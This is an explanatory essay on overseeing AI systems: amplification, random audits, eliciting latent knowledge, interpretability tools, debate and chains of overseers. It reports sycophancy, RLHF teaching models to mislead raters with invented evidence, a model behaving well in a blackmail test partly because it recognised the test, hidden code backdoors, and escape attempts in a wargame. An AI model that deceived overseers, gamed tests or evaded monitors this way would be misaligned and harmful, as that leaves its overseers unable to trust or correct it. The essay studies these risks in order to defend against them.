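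Christiano called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive, and wasn't optimistic about finding a starting system that was already good at modelling users or spotting ambiguity. Christiano hoped for a system that would get better at those skills as it grew, without working against its users. Christiano granted that potentially dangerous misunderstandings might become more common, but thought it would be enough if the AI could discuss that risk coherently with people and act sensibly given its limits.

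Splitting may also lose less than Dai feared. Saunders quoted Christiano's report of a game in which two debaters tell a judge what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support that claim by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. So people can at least sometimes break up knowledge that they normally use all at once. But the pixels contain everything needed to determine what the picture shows, whereas whether someone wants coffee may depend on a promise they made last month, which dividing up the request won't reveal.

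Dai also asked why, if overseers would apply a learned procedure to tiny inputs, researchers shouldn't just write that procedure as a program. Christiano answered that people can do more with small inputs than hand-written code can, and that amplification might make a correct but very slow program fast enough to use. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about an even chance that it would rest on an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understood, rather than a messy one learned from people. Such a core would describe how to reason about a question, not what people want, but someone would still have to specify it correctly.

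### When raters see everything

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually read them whole, so they can use all their common sense, but the answers can also sway them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

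OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the test and trial results. The episode supports Christiano's premise that people can recognize a problem they can't define, but it also shows that this ability is of little use if nobody gives their judgment any weight in training.

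Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy's effect on users in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who talked to a flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, were more willing to use it again and rated its answers higher, so training on their ratings would have made it more flattering.

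Raters can also be wrong about plain facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 for programming problems. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the checks people were likely to run.

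These two failures need different remedies. More time, better tools or more expert raters should help when raters miss faults in a program. They may do little when a user enjoys hearing that a quarrel was the other person's fault, because the rating accurately reflects what that user likes. The designers then have to decide whether "what the user wants" means what pleases the user now or what the user would be glad of later. OpenAI chose the first meaning by default when it trained on thumbs-up ratings.

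### A program that solves the cube and does something else

Yudkowsky's memo, which MIRI published, describes a gap that remains even if the raters are careful and nobody flatters them. Someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. They can run the program on a thousand scrambled cubes, check that it solves them all and reward it for using fewer moves. But the program would still pass every test if it also manipulated the computer's memory chips to give off mobile phone signals.

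Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. X is the property that people can test for, here solving the cube. They want a program optimized for X alone, with no hidden side effect Y. A score for X is easy to write, but nobody can write one for the absence of every possible Y. A team that doesn't care about hidden side effects can train on the score for X. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind would plausibly add two years to a careful team's work. The coffee rater has the same problem, since a good cup of coffee doesn't show whether the AI copied the number of the credit card it paid with.

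A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because a program it wrote would have only the properties that the person's own program would have. This was one reason Yudkowsky remained excited about Christiano's thinking. An imitation exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would also be fairly safe. But if we know only that a human judge can't tell the imitation from a person, it may do anything the judge can't detect. Exact imitation is also harder than doing better. For example, beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference.

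Christiano agreed, but replied that the approach did not rely on perfect imitation and had two other parts. The first was informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer would understand the weaker system's thinking well enough to recognize when an action was serving a harmful Y. For example, the part of the network that produces explanations could share internal settings with the part that chooses actions. The second was to search for situations in which the system was especially likely to behave badly, or to prove that it wouldn't. Christiano thought both were hard, and wrote that if he were convinced either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

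### Random audits

Informed oversight takes a lot of work because the overseer has to examine a system's reasoning in detail, so *Paul's research agenda FAQ* proposes doing it rarely and at random. The system learns to answer questions about why it acted. Occasionally, the amplified team investigates an answer thoroughly and penalizes the system very heavily if it finds any subversion. The FAQ compares this to tax evasion, which few people would risk if the punishment were horrific enough, even with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it.

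Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* develops the same idea with an AI that writes essays using a library. The overseer wants to rule out plagiarism but has time to check only a few of the books. Saunders proposed checking a random selection and making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Jeremy Bentham had proposed the same penalty rule for criminal law in 1789.

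Let *g* be what the system gains from a forbidden action and *P* the penalty if the overseer catches it, and suppose that the system also loses the gain when caught. If the overseer audits 1 per cent of actions and audits detect 90 per cent of the forbidden actions they examine, the chance of catching any given violation is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent. The expected value of a violation is then 0.991*g* − 0.009*P*, which is negative only if *P* is more than about 110 times *g*.

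| Share of actions audited | Share of violations an audit detects | Chance of catching a violation | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0.11 times the gain |
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 110 times the gain |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 1,110 times the gain |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | about 100,000 times the gain |
| any | 0% | 0% | no penalty is enough |

A bigger penalty can make up for rare audits only if those audits sometimes find violations. An auditor who only runs the cube program and reads its solutions will miss the phone signals, however many cubes the auditor tries. Wrongly condemning honest actions also raises the penalty needed. If audits condemned 40 per cent of the honest actions they covered, the penalty would have to be about 198 times the gain to make honesty the better choice. If they condemned 90 per cent, the same share as for violations, no penalty would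 be large enough.

Saunders noticed another side effect. An AI that isn't sure whether it is plagiarizing will avoid subjects that many people have written about. It might analyse an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare to reduce the risk of accidentally repeating someone's argument. It would also prefer actions in which any faults would be hard to detect.

The scheme assumes an agent that cares about penalties and can foresee them. The FAQ describes the system as so scared of an audit that it doesn't want to try anything. But in reinforcement learning, a penalty adjusts the network after the fact, and the network needn't foresee it. If each violation has a 0.9 per cent chance of detection, a hundred violations have about a 40 per cent chance of all going undetected. Training would then reward every one of them and might establish the habit before the first penalty. Saunders listed as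 an assumption that the AI can correctly model the rewards it faces. And an AI that pursues something other than reward may not care about the penalty.

The FAQ acknowledges that much rests on the system's explanations and that nothing guarantees they match what the system was actually thinking. It argues that honest explanations are probably the easiest to give, because a capable auditor will find inconsistencies in false ones. This is reasonable for a company's accounts, where the auditor can compare invoices with bank statements, but weaker if the explanation is the only record the auditor has.

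### Asking a system what it knows

By 2021 Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which took on this problem directly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault with a diamond in it. An AI operates the vault's locks and alarms. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these lets a thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI had to account for the tampering to predict the footage, so in some sense it knows about the tampering.

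Christiano and colleagues considered adding a "reporter" to the AI, which would use the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People could train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, hoping that it becomes a direct translator, which puts the information in those calculations into human terms. But it could become a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers on simple cases. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the human simulator's answer is that the diamond is there.

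As with Demski's bridge-builder, more training data of the same sort won't distinguish them. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the data even favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake. Extra cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI could find ways around them.

They expected significant progress, or at least a clear idea of why the problem was hard, by the end of 2022. The Alignment Research Center also offered prizes for proposals, and its *ELK prize results* discuss one that rewards reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video and the plan. The counterexample is a human simulator that could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then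 depend on the internal state without revealing what the AI knows.

### How far people can read a model's reasoning now

In 2026, overseers have two main ways to find out why a language model did something. They can read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or use tools that interpret its internal activity.

An auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning now misses more of what the model thinks than before. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

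The tools for reading a model's internal activity have improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into an English description. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

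This avoids part of the problem with the vault's reporter. No person labels the descriptions, so this training doesn't reward the describer for describing what a person would believe. But it doesn't directly reward truthfulness either. A description only has to help the other copy recover the numbers, and false details might do that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

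Their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows what such a tool adds to a rating. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail the engineer, gave an ethical reason, and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the tool's descriptions of its internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool found signs that the model recognized a test more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model almost never said so.

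Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies internal patterns linked to words that the model isn't saying, and researchers can alter these patterns to see what changes. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer about the number of legs changed from eight to six, so the pattern influenced the answer. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes the same check on a blackmail test. Patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the test's emails. When researchers suppressed them, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognizing the test. A rater who saw only the model's refusal to blackmail would have given it full marks and could not have detected this.

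This is a limited form of informed oversight, and Anthropic already uses it. Lindsey reported that tools that turn internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors for the company's deployed models, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's team has also moved away from trying to explain a network completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

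Incomplete tools are still valuable for audits, because they can raise the chance of detection above zero, which a penalty needs in order to deter. Solving Yudkowsky's problem requires more, because a tool that finds some hidden side effects can't show that there are no others, and nobody knows how many it misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and AI agents equipped with it did better than others at working out what was wrong. The researchers knew the answer in advance, so they could count the misses. To measure the 90 per cent in the deterrence sum for a real system, an overseer would need a list of all the system's harmful actions, including those nobody had found.

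## Can overseers built from AI systems be trusted to judge stronger ones?

Christiano's answer to the problem of hidden side effects that Yudkowsky raised relied on an overseer more capable than the system it examines. People won't stay more capable than AI systems without help, so iterated amplification builds each overseer from a human and copies of the previous AI. This makes the regress literal, because a team using the ninth system judges the tenth, a team using the eighth judged the ninth, and so on back to the first system, which people have to check themselves.

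### What the induction has to show

The induction that Cotra summarized works like a row of dominoes, which all fall if the first one falls and each knocks over the next. Spelled out, it needs four things to be true:

1. The first system, A[0], is trustworthy. This is the base case.
2. If A[n] is trustworthy, so is a team made up of the human, H, and many copies of A[n].
3. The team is capable enough to judge the next system, A[n+1].
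4. The team's judgments produce an A[n+1] that is trustworthy too.

Christiano was hopeful because each step up in capability can be small. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can have an aligned one with an IQ of 199 to help. Training changes a network gradually, so the best trusted system never has to be far behind the one in training.

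Christiano asked that each system perform well on average and never work against its users. Dai pointed out that a team of systems meeting both conditions could still overlook a fault in A[n+1], the stronger system it was judging, because a team that does no harm itself may fail to recognize harm in something else. Christiano replied that the team would spend about half its effort searching repeatedly, throughout training, for a situation where the new system behaves badly. Suppose the team misses a real fault in 10 per cent of its attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance that ten attempts all miss it is one in ten billion. But if the team can't recognize some kind of deception, its misses aren't independent, and it will miss that deception however many times it searches.

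### A bureaucracy of one-day workers

In a memo for MIRI, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that a team of trustworthy members is itself trustworthy. Christiano had described a team of people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, someone in a room who knows only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the person inside doesn't, so they can't use the room to order a meal they would like. A bureaucracy of kind people could likewise carry out a plan that none of them understood, without their kindness having any effect on it.

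The memo's test case is the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Training is like walking downhill in fog. The slope underfoot shows which way is down, but the walker also needs to know how the slope is changing to choose how far to step. For a network with a million adjustable settings, the full table of those changes, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization gets the useful information without writing out the table.

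Suppose each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, but not calculus. Yudkowsky doubted that a metaphor could explain the method well enough for them to design anything with it. The workers might still produce the method by following the steps of a larger program without understanding them, but then they couldn't tell whether the program was using it for good or ill. Worse, the program might be a search for whatever makes the workers report high approval. If the search were smarter than the workers, Yudkowsky expected it to find ways to fool them.

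Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and that well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful search. But he argued that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures", so the aim is to start with agents that aren't under such pressures and combine them in ways that add none.

An optimization pressure here is any process that tries out options and keeps those that score well. If a team arranges a client's trip by having one worker find the flights, another book the hotel and H check that the dates match, nothing in the process selects for influence over the client. If the team instead drafts ten thousand messages and sends the one most likely to make the client say yes, it is selecting for manipulation, even if every worker is honest.

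This reply replaces a doubtful general law with a rule for building teams. The rule works only as well as people can tell dangerous searches from harmless ones, such as a search for the cheapest flight. That ability depends on the theoretical progress Christiano was counting on.

The disagreement was also about whether thinking can be divided at all. Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expected even people who work in short stretches to reach good enough answers eventually. He proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them made different predictions and running the experiment.

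### Trust on old tasks and new ones

Armstrong objected to the idea that a step could "preserve alignment", because an AI is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. If it could also write to people, it might reduce spam by threatening the senders.

Armstrong wrote T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the courses of action open to it. A test might show that if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on the same tasks and options. But people build A[n+1] to do more, so they need it to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which the test doesn't show. Suppose A[1] arranges meetings and can edit a calendar, while A[2] will negotiate contracts and can spend money. Even if A[2] arranges meetings faithfully, that won't show how it will treat a supplier.

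The plan addresses this by having the team judge A[2] on contracts before anyone relies on it. The copies of A[1] needn't negotiate anything. One could read a single clause and another could look up a price, much like the jobs they already do, and H would combine the results. This works only if the assistants can already be trusted with each piece of a new task and H can combine the pieces soundly.

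Armstrong doubted both. An assistant often can't tell whether its piece of a task is harmless without knowing the context. In one of his examples, an AI driving someone to an important meeting must decide whether it may run over a pigeon, which could be one of thousands in the city or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every assistant the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the task, a problem similar to Dai's dilemma about small questions. H also depends on the assistants' summaries and predictions, and a summary can steer its reader even if every sentence in it is true.

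Armstrong also described how a seemingly harmless habit could create pressure to manipulate H. Suppose H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan and stops as soon as one appeals to H. The next system learns to reproduce what the team does, so it learns to quickly produce plans that appeal to H. Armstrong expected that a few more rounds would produce systems extremely adept at manipulating H, who would have only those systems to help detect the manipulation.

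In the discussion under Armstrong's critique, Dai pointed out that the chain is supposed to pass on corrigibility rather than good conduct on a list of tasks. Corrigibility is a better candidate because the same disposition could govern work on both calendars and contracts. In Armstrong's notation, though, the induction would still have to assume that corrigibility on P[n] carries over to P[n+1]. Seeing A[n] keep people in control when it can edit a calendar provides evidence about P[n], but the options that matter most for control, such as copying itself to another computer, may first appear in P[n+1].

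### Where the first trustworthy system comes from

The perfect imitation of a person that appealed to Yudkowsky would make a good A[0], because it would have the person's motives as well as their abilities. But Yudkowsky objected that only a very powerful learner could produce one, since it would have to find programs as complex as a human brain. Such a learner would already be dangerous, and nobody would have aligned it. Yudkowsky also asked why people who could make it imitate faithfully wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. A weaker learner would be safer, but its imitation would be inexact, which brings back the problem of hidden side effects.

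The two had discussed training a million different imitators, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and comparing their predictions with what a real person does. In the memo for MIRI, Yudkowsky estimated how much human work this would take. Suppose a dishonest imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing each real message with a harmful one. That leaves less probability for what the person would really have written, so it predicts the real messages slightly less well than an honest imitator does. Each comparison with a real person favours the honest imitator by a factor of only 1/0.999999. Shifting the odds by a factor of 2.7 takes about a million comparisons, and shifting them by a factor of 1,000 takes about seven million. Each comparison requires a person to think for a day, so seven million would take some 19,000 years of human work.

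Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce this to a small, fixed number of comparisons per dishonest imitator. But by then he had become pessimistic about using large collections of imitators. He agreed that a plan that made AI a million times slower would be hopeless, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a plan fail.

The plan didn't rely on exact imitation, and Christiano expected the imitations to "mess up all over the place". He hoped that, with informed oversight and the search for bad situations, a less intelligent imitation would be less useful but wouldn't acquire harmful aims. In the 2017 exchange he had also said that the first system could be less capable than a person and similar in kind to the AI of the time.

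Starting with a weak system makes the base case more plausible, because people can test the system thoroughly and survive its failures. It also makes the argument depend more on the later steps, which have to cover a larger gap in capability. A laboratory starting such a chain in 2026 would have to choose between an old model that it could examine at leisure and a recent one that would be a far better assistant but harder to check.

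### Inspecting thoughts one at a time

Commenting on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky argued that the scheme assumes what it is meant to achieve. If people could examine each small step of an AI's reasoning and recognize features that guarantee the whole will be intelligent, corrigible and aligned, they would already have solved the alignment problem and could use that knowledge to build an aligned AI directly. He compared the indirect route to building an aeroplane by joining birds into ever larger platforms, which would work only for someone who already understood aerodynamics and so didn't need the birds.

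He added that much of intelligence never appears as a written step. Someone who can talk about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something essential. So the inspectors would have to approve steps such as "develop a feel for Go by playing", and it isn't clear what they would look for.

Christiano agreed with part of this. He thought that any safe method of amplification could probably also be used to build a safe AI without amplification, though this would take far more resources. But people can know which steps are safe without knowing which are effective, so an AI built directly from approved steps might be uselessly slow. He also thought Yudkowsky had misread the proposal. The overseer judges actions, and looks inside the system only to help judge them or to find situations where the system might misbehave. If the AI has worked out how an action would cause a catastrophe, Christiano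 hoped that explaining this to the overseer wouldn't be much harder than working it out.

Checking steps can be much easier than finding them, as in mathematical proof. A simple program can confirm that every line of a proof follows from earlier ones, although it could never have discovered the proof. Checking each line is enough because logicians have a rule guaranteeing that valid steps lead to a valid conclusion. Nobody has a comparable rule guaranteeing that harmless thoughts add up to a harmless plan. Yudkowsky is right that finding one would be most of the work, but amplification would still be useful because people would need a practical way to search for steps that pass.

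Christiano hoped that alignment would turn out like cryptography, where a well-designed program stays secure against faster computers if its users choose longer keys. He put the chance of this at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky put it at less than one in ten.

### Experiments on dividing the work

The first experiments set motives aside and tested whether divided work can add up to a correct answer. In *Supervising strong learners*, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei used algorithmic problems that break down into easier ones of the same kind. The system's combined answers to the easier problems became its training targets for the harder ones. It learned to solve the harder problems this way, though an algorithm did the human's part.

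Ought (2020), a research organization, tested divided reasoning with people and no machine learning. It wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, then showed each participant only one step of an argument, without the review. Participants who judged a claim with no supporting argument did no better than chance. With one or two layers of supporting steps, their combined judgments beat chance across a range of settings, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible on its own. So people who each see only one step can catch some bad arguments, at least when the arguments are short.

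Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, ran a similar loop on small networks and looked for ways it fails. In one task, the network had to find a route through a grid of connected rooms. It began with single rooms. In each of twelve rounds, the researchers joined its routes through smaller grids into a route through a larger one, then trained it to produce the longer route directly.

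The results depended heavily on the starting network's accuracy. A network that began with 99.4 per cent accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9 per cent on grids of two to thirteen rooms by the end, while one that began with 79.9 per cent averaged 19.4 per cent. If the errors were independent, joining thirteen single-room routes would give a correct result 92 per cent of the time with the better network and 5 per cent with the worse one. A network that is right on four single rooms out of five is therefore a poor starting point, even when every joining rule is perfect.

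In an addition task, the rule for joining the workers' answers was faulty. It split long numbers into blocks, had a worker add each pair of blocks, and wrote the results side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, where the blocks give 33 and 77 and the answer is 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405. Both workers added correctly, but the carry between blocks was outside either worker's task. Training on such answers improved the network at first, then made it worse. When the researchers filtered out every case with a carry between blocks, the network kept improving. It also solved new sums that needed such carries, perhaps because it had learned to carry within blocks.

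A third task went less well. The network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, using the rule of cutting the string in two and keeping the longer of the runs found in each half. This rule can miss a run that crosses the cut. For example, 01111 followed by 11200 contains a run of six 1s, but the halves contain runs of only four and two. The network's accuracy fell toward zero when the run across the cut was three or more symbols longer than any run within a half. Filtering out wrong answers didn't help, because the remaining examples contained no run that long.

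These are small-scale versions of Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, where the workers are honest and competent but errors arise when their answers are combined. Shin and colleagues found that the loop's combined answers still made better training targets than the network's own attempts at whole problems, both here and on more realistic programming and reasoning tasks. But the researchers could write the filters because they knew exactly where the joining rules failed. Nobody has a list of such failures for a team of AI systems interpreting what a client wants.

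### Two AI systems and a judge

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems play a version of the hidden-picture game before a judge weaker than either. Each system looks for the weak piece of the other's argument, so the judge doesn't need to examine every piece.

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that it isn't prime, but finding its factors may take far more computation than either has. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest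 debater knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the chosen range into ten, for six divisions in all, guessing finds the flaw in one debate in a million. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it affects amplification as well. It also arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns more the further off the estimate is. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10 per cent chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will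 probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it splits that range the same way, the next estimate is off by about 0.01, so obscuring the flaw earns the prover very little.

But the estimator can also defeat some honest arguments by assigning a small probability of error to every part. The proof therefore requires an honest prover to have a *stable* argument, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority means discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its steps, ρ can be as high as 10. Over five levels of division, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal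 grows roughly as ρ⁵, which is about 1,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

Under these conditions, the theorem implies that a prover trained to the game's equilibrium will answer nearly all questions correctly. The conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and five levels, guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy requires the prover to have a stable argument, and to know the answer to every part, on all but about one question in 400,000. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability contained a mistake. Three of the authors found the mistake and corrected it in a July 2026 revision. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores an alternative with a single prover and no opponent.

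The proof also treats human judgment as an oracle, so a correct answer is defined as whatever follows from the judge's answers to the smallest questions. If the judge is wrong about what a user wants, or is swayed by flattery, the theorem guarantees that the system will reproduce the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

Experiments with language models have tested a more modest claim, that a critic helps a weak judge recognize a stronger model's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argue for it. The same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared its verdicts with those it gave when it heard only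 the proposer. Because every problem had a known answer, they could score exactly how well the judge identified both right and wrong solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
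| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

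Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, so its improvement is good evidence that a judge can use help from a much stronger model. It is weaker evidence that such a judge can be trusted, because the critics were free to give their honest opinion and nobody had trained them to win. A critic could deliberately help a bad solution pass by agreeing with it, and in these experiments the same model was both proposer and critic.

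### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger system does try to get past its overseer, and estimated how well a whole chain of overseers would do. They set language models against each other in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and a judge without access to the source material picks one.
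- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a malicious behaviour in a working program, and an overseer inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a model playing an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while another model tries to stop it, and a third decides what happens.

The researchers rated players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each one lost. They compared each model's ratings as an overseer and as an opponent with a rating of its general ability. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but not better persuaders. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, though mainly because more capable models wrote more working backdoors, not subtler ones.

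From these ratings, Engels and colleagues calculated the chance that a chain would hold if each model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then became the next overseer. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. More links make each contest easier but add another opportunity to fail. Let D be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of links, and *a* the overseer's advantage when the two sides are equally capable. If general ability helps both sides equally, the chance that the whole chain holds is

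1 / (1 + 10^((D/*n* − *a*)/400))^*n*

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Links in the chain | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Christiano's small steps help only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight for systems of equal ability. If it isn't, smaller steps make failure more likely. Even when overseeing is easier, the best chain here fails two times out of three.

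With a gap of 400 points and the best number of links for each of the four games, the estimated chances of success were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. A judge who picked sides at random in Debate would be right half the time, so that figure is less impressive than it looks.

These figures are rough. The researchers ran only single contests and calculated the results for chains, assuming that one link's failure doesn't affect the next. The general ratings of their models span only 274 points, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The models are also old by now, and they cheated because they were prompted to.

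In the calculation, each model also becomes the next overseer once the previous overseer has beaten it. But finding a backdoor in a model's program shows only that the model will write backdoors. To make that model fit to judge the next one, someone would have to change what it is trying to do and then find out whether the change had worked.

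## What do the training examples leave undecided?

Even if every overseer in the chain is reliable and the last one never misjudges a case, it still judges only the cases it is given, and the trained system will meet others. How the system handles those depends on which cases the trainers chose and how heavily they weighted each one.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests for coffee, and ten come from people who have given up caffeine but forgot to say so. Their requests look the same as everyone else's. A perfect judge gives a penalty of 1 for bringing any of these ten people regular coffee, and 0.05 for the nuisance each time the system asks a question first. Never asking adds up to a penalty of 10 and always asking to 50, so training favours a system that never asks. Now suppose the trainers count those ten requests ten times each. Never asking then adds up to 100 and always asking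 to 54.5, so training favours a system that asks. The judge's verdicts were the same both times, so it was the trainers who decided, by choosing a weight, how much serving caffeine to someone who has given it up matters compared with asking an annoying question.

The people who collect training examples can also decide how much weight each situation gets without noticing that they are doing so. If they collect all their requests in one office on weekday mornings, they give requests from every other place and time a weight of zero.

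### A coin that never moved

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

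The reward was correct in every training level, so a better judge would have made no difference. Going right always led to the coin in those levels, so the rewards were consistent with both "get the coin" and "go right".

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

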